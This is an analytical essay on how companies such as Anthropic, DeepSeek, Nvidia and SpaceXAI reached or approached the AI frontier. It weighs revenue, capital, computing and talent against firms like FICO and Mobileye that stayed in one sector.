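Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice-president of research until 2021, when he, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left after a disagreement about safety and founded Anthropic. DoNews' *把OpenAI按在地上摩擦，Anthropic怎么做到的？* (2026), a Chinese history of the rivalry, quotes an employee who says that Anthropic concentrated early on businesses, safety and programming. Anthropic later passed OpenAI in revenue, but its founders had already learned to build frontier models at OpenAI, so they didn't need to learn this by working in one sector first.

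They didn't get the money from a sector either. Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to the prospectus figures in Parekh's *Anthropic's S-1, more on "Mo' Money & Mo' Problems"* (2026). But one of its models briefly topped a widely used ranking in March 2024, a year before its coding agent, Claude Code, came out, so Anthropic had a frontier model first and then used it to win the coding market.

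Investors paid for the years in between. 虎嗅网's *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026) reports from the prospectus that computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic 1,056% of its revenue in 2023, 160% in 2025 and 48% in the first half of 2026. So in 2023, customers covered less than a tenth of the computing bill. Between 2023 and 2025, the ratio of cost to revenue fell about 2.6-fold a year. At that rate, by the same formula, revenue would catch up with computing costs after two and a half years, around the start of 2026, and it did. But Anthropic's revenue was growing roughly tenfold a year, which few companies in any industry have managed.

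By June 2026 Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion, $110.8 billion of it in the first half of that year. It had raised the other $30 billion or so before 2026, six times what customers had paid it in the previous three years. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic had spent very little of the total, since it still had about $131 billion on hand. On that view, Anthropic needed only about $10 billion of outside money to reach the frontier and start making an operating profit, an amount the factory vendor would need 300 years to take in.

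The timing of the fundraising offers the entrant some encouragement. Most of the money arrived after coding revenue had taken off, so success in one sector seems to have made investors willing to put in much more. However, the company already had a frontier model. The legal start-up Harvey also attracted investors by doing well in its sector, but they were funding a larger legal business.

### Coding was not a neglected sector

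Microsoft's GitHub began offering Copilot, a programming assistant built on an OpenAI model, in 2021. Until 2024 most such tools did little more than complete lines as a programmer typed, according to *How Claude Code Is Reshaping Software—and Anthropic*. By early 2025 Cursor and Windsurf were selling agents that could build a feature from a plain description, and Claude Code launched around the same time. Anthropic therefore entered a market that already had several competitors, and its product depended on an expensive frontier model.

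OpenAI gave business customers less attention than their spending deserved. DoNews blames OpenAI's ventures into video, hardware and robots for its slow response in coding. Anthropic declined to build image generators, browsers or shopping tools, and gets 80% of its business from companies, according to EMARKETER's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI*. EMARKETER expected only 5.4% of American internet users to use Claude weekly in 2026, compared with 30% for ChatGPT. In late 2025, Anthropic forecast that it would earn $3.8 billion that year by selling direct access to its models, while OpenAI forecast $1.8 billion. This resembles web search in 1998, when the portals undervalued a market they all served.

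Coding also has an advantage over farming and manufacturing because a better coding agent helps its developer build the next model, which a better milk forecast doesn't do. Claude writes 90% of its own code, according to the prospectus as covered in LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as making this loop the core of the business plan, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it can't speed up its own research.

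Anthropic has made less progress in expanding from coding into other work. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic planned to build strong coding ability first and general-use products afterwards. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, reports that business users who don't write code bring in less than $75 a month on average. Meanwhile, 11,900 customers each spend more than $100,000.

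### How far Anthropic passed OpenAI

Anthropic had more revenue than OpenAI for the first time in the second quarter of 2026, according to Wall Street Journal figures in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Beats OpenAI in Revenue for First Time* (2026). Anthropic's numbers in the table come from its prospectus, and OpenAI's from press reports.

| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic's revenue | OpenAI's revenue |
|---|---|---|
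| First | $4.7 billion | $5.7 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $6.7 billion |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion |

Anthropic counts everything that customers pay for its models through cloud partners as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share in some of these channels (凤凰网, *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元*, 2026). This difference can't explain all of Anthropic's lead. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, 2026). Even if Anthropic left out its partners' share, its revenue would still be higher than OpenAI's unless the partners kept more than 80% of those sales.

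Adoption figures show a much narrower lead. In October, 44.8% of the American businesses in Ramp's data paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, according to Kharazian. Anthropic had first passed OpenAI on this measure in April. It led about 41% to 39% in May and 44% to 40% in July, according to *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026). Ramp's sample of over 70,000 organisations over-represents technology companies and misses large corporations that manage their expenses elsewhere.

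OpenAI's revenue has recovered more than its share of customers. Its sales rose nearly 50% in the third quarter, slightly faster than Anthropic's 47%, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). OpenAI had put more resources into its coding agent, Codex, and dropped projects such as its video app. *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿* (孙, 2026) reports that OpenAI's business revenue doubled in the quarter while consumer revenue grew 20%, leaving the two about equal. Business customers must therefore have accounted for about $2.5 billion of the $3.3 billion increase.

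Anthropic caused some of its own difficulties. Kitson cites Kharazian's view that the high price and strict data-storage terms of its Fable model put customers off. Lower prices and discounts also cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). But OpenAI paid heavily for its growth, with an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the quarter. Anthropic lost $567 million, partly because it had to buy expensive computing power at short notice.

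A lead in revenue is also weak evidence of better models. Mowshowitz thinks the practical quality of Anthropic's models dipped in the third quarter, when the company earned $7 billion more than OpenAI.

Anthropic still needs outside capital. Its commitments, mostly for computing, had reached $895.4 billion by the time it amended its prospectus. In November it raised a record $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*.

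### DeepSeek and the hedge fund that paid for it

DeepSeek fits the entrant's argument better than Anthropic does. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had co-founded High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used machine learning to trade shares. High-Flyer says it made its first trades with a deep-learning model in October 2016 and used AI in nearly all its strategies by the end of 2017. In 2021 it built a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips for around 1 billion yuan, or $155 million, a year before the United States restricted sales of such chips to China. Liang started DeepSeek in 2023 with High-Flyer's money.

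A hedge fund can afford this because its revenue grows with the money it manages. Suppose a fund manages $10 billion and charges 1% a year plus 20% of any gains. If its investments gain 10%, it earns $100 million plus $200 million. If it then manages twice as much money with the same return, it earns twice as much without connecting its software to any new factories. The growth stops only when its trades become large enough to move prices against it.

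High-Flyer provided DeepSeek with money, chips, and engineers who could make thousands of chips work together. Its trading data did not carry over because share prices are of little use for teaching a model to write or reason.

DeepSeek became famous for how little it seemed to spend. Its technical report on the V3 model, from December 2024, gives the cost of the final training run as

2.788 million chip-hours × $2 per hour = $5.576 million

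The run used 2,048 chips for about 57 days. The $2 is an assumed rental price, and the total excludes salaries and, according to the report, earlier research and experiments. If the final run took up the same share of research computing as at MiniMax and Z.ai, DeepSeek's research computing would have cost $24–46 million. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that the servers available to DeepSeek and High-Flyer had cost about $1.6 billion, though outsiders can't verify this. DeepSeek later reported that turning V3 into its reasoning model, R1, cost $294,000, not counting the cost of V3 itself.

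DeepSeek's R1 did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many tests in January 2025, four months after OpenAI released a preview of o1. This was remarkable for a company that began as a trading firm's side project, but DeepSeek had caught up with a released model and hadn't passed the leaders. Liang has said its main constraint was access to advanced chips, not money. By 2026 DeepSeek was one of several Chinese developers working some months behind the American leaders. Cloutier and colleagues compared Anthropic's models with open models from two of the others, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

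Finance was only partly a neglected sector. The leading AI companies didn't sell trading systems, but hedge funds had used statistical methods for decades. High-Flyer became known for using deep learning and a large computing cluster, so its success is poor evidence of what a company can do with a regression on a laptop.

### What Nvidia carried over from games

Nvidia spent its early years making graphics chips for computer games, and this hardware turned out to suit machine learning. A 1,920 by 1,080 screen has about 2.1 million pixels, so a game that redraws it 60 times a second has to work out about 124 million colours every second. Most of these calculations don't depend on one another, so a graphics chip does thousands at once. A neural-network layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs needs a million multiplications, which the chip can also do in any order.

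Researchers still needed a convenient way to program graphics chips. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, software that let them use its chips for general calculations. The company's revenue that year was about $4 billion, mostly from graphics, which allowed it to keep developing CUDA long before AI brought in much money. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto used two Nvidia gaming cards to train AlexNet, a network that recognises objects in photographs, in less than a week. AlexNet won a well-known competition with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, and other researchers quickly copied the approach.

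Nvidia's sales to data centres first exceeded its sales for games in mid-2020, helped by its purchase of the networking company Mellanox. Its rival AMD had also sold graphics chips to gamers for years, but far fewer AI researchers had learned to use its software. Revenue from games was therefore not enough on its own to lead in AI chips. Nvidia had also spent years developing its CUDA software, which most customers hadn't asked for.

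Nvidia is a very successful case of indirect entry, with Intel, the main supplier of data-centre processors, in the position IBM once held. But Nvidia won the market for AI hardware, and selling chips to OpenAI is different from building a better model than OpenAI's. It also didn't win the games market by using machine learning.

### SpaceXAI bought its way in

Elon Musk's xAI, founded in 2023 with no earlier AI business to draw on, had a model among the top three within 17 months. It hired researchers from established laboratories, raised about $12 billion in 2024, and installed 100,000 Nvidia chips in a former factory in Memphis in about four months. In February 2026 it became part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, which then raised $75 billion in a public share offering in June. According to Nolan, the offering valued SpaceX at $1.77 trillion.

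xAI got money from SpaceX, and perhaps also experience in building large facilities quickly. It got data from users' posts on X, the social network it had bought in 2025. SpaceX had itself beaten complacent incumbents in rocket launches as a newcomer, but it did so with cheaper, reusable rockets rather than with predictions.

In October 2026, 6.3% of the businesses in Ramp's data paid SpaceXAI, up from 4.1% a month earlier. Kharazian thinks SpaceXAI could be the next Anthropic, because it is following the same path from coding to a popular agent and has an "immense compute advantage". If it kept growing at that rate and OpenAI's share didn't change, it would catch up with OpenAI in about 16 months. But one month's gain is a weak basis for a forecast, and some of these businesses may only be trying it out.

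SpaceXAI's compute advantage is also less clear. Epoch AI estimated that SpaceXAI used about half as much computing power as Anthropic in December 2025, and SpaceXAI has since rented a whole data centre to Anthropic. It probably has more capacity for each customer, which would let it cut prices or spend more on training, but the spare capacity may just mean that it has too few customers.

### Companies that won a sector and stayed there

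These four companies are famous because they succeeded, so they are weak evidence of how often success in one market leads to the frontier. Many companies did well with machine learning and never got close to the frontier.

FICO may be the clearest example of a simple method coming to dominate an industry. Founded in 1956 as Fair, Isaac and Company, it sold lenders scorecards that added up points for facts about an applicant, much like the equal-weight formulas that Dawes studied. Its scores became the standard in American consumer lending. In its 2025 financial year, almost seventy years after its founding, FICO had revenue of about $2 billion and a profit of around $650 million. That profit would cover about an eighth of what OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024.

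FICO's owners also have no obvious reason to spend it that way. The more profitable the niche a company dominates, the more it has to lose by leaving. It can instead improve its product, pay dividends or buy back its shares, all of which are much safer than competing with Google.

Mobileye, whose cameras warn drivers of collisions, had revenue of about $1.7 billion in 2024 and far more driving data than most newcomers could collect, but it has never been a leading developer of general-purpose models. When its co-founder Amnon Shashua wanted to build language models, he helped start a separate company, AI21 Labs, with money from outside investors. His skill and reputation were easier to transfer to the new company than Mobileye's data or revenue.

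Renaissance Technologies, an American hedge fund, further weakens the case for generalizing from DeepSeek. It has made billions of dollars from statistical trading, and Peter Brown and Robert Mercer, who have both led the fund, previously worked on speech recognition and translation at IBM. Renaissance had the money and skill to enter language modelling early, but it kept trading. The founder of High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, wanted to build general AI even though the fund could make money without it.

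Success in one sector doesn't usually lead to the frontier, and ByteDance is the best exception. It grew through machine-learned recommendations and now develops Doubao, one of China's most popular chatbots. But its revenue passed $100 billion a year because it competed for the attention of everyone with a phone, and farming and manufacturing don't offer a market like that. ByteDance also has not overtaken the leading American developers.

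### Money alone was not enough either

Some well-funded companies aimed from the start to build general-purpose models and still fell behind. Inflection AI raised $1.3 billion in June 2023, and nine months later Microsoft hired most of its staff. Adept, a start-up founded by former Google and OpenAI researchers, raised $350 million in 2023 to build AI that could operate other software. Amazon hired its co-founders the next year. The German company Aleph Alpha announced more than $500 million of funding in late 2023, but within a year its chief executive concluded that building a large European language model wasn't enough of a business.

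These sums now look small. Amazon promised Anthropic up to $4 billion in September 2023, and Google promised up to $2 billion a month later. Anthropic also had business customers who paid more as its models improved, while Inflection offered a free chatbot that earned very little. Revenue from a sector may therefore help a developer keep competing once it has a frontier model. Meta hasn't reached the front either, despite its enormous computing budget.

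### Where the decisive resource came from

The resource listed in the table as most important in each case is a matter of judgement. Others might reasonably rank capital above skill for Anthropic, because its founders could not have trained a frontier model without capital.

| Company | Decisive resource | Where it came from | Did simple methods in a neglected industry supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
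| Anthropic | Skilled people, then capital | OpenAI, then investors and cloud companies | No |
| DeepSeek | Computing power | Profits from trading shares | Partly, since the AI leaders ignored trading, but High-Flyer used deep learning |
| Nvidia | Chip designs and the software to program them | Sales to gamers | No, and it won the market for hardware |
| SpaceXAI | Capital and computing power | Investors and Musk's other companies | No |

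DeepSeek comes closest to what the entrant hopes to do, but even its success depended on unusual features of finance. A fund can grow without installing anything at a customer's site, and High-Flyer bought its chips before export controls made them scarce. To repeat this, a newcomer would have to find another market where a good prediction earns hundreds of millions of dollars at almost no extra cost. Coding offers a different advantage, because progress there also speeds up model building. Markets with either feature are so attractive that they are unlikely to stay neglected.
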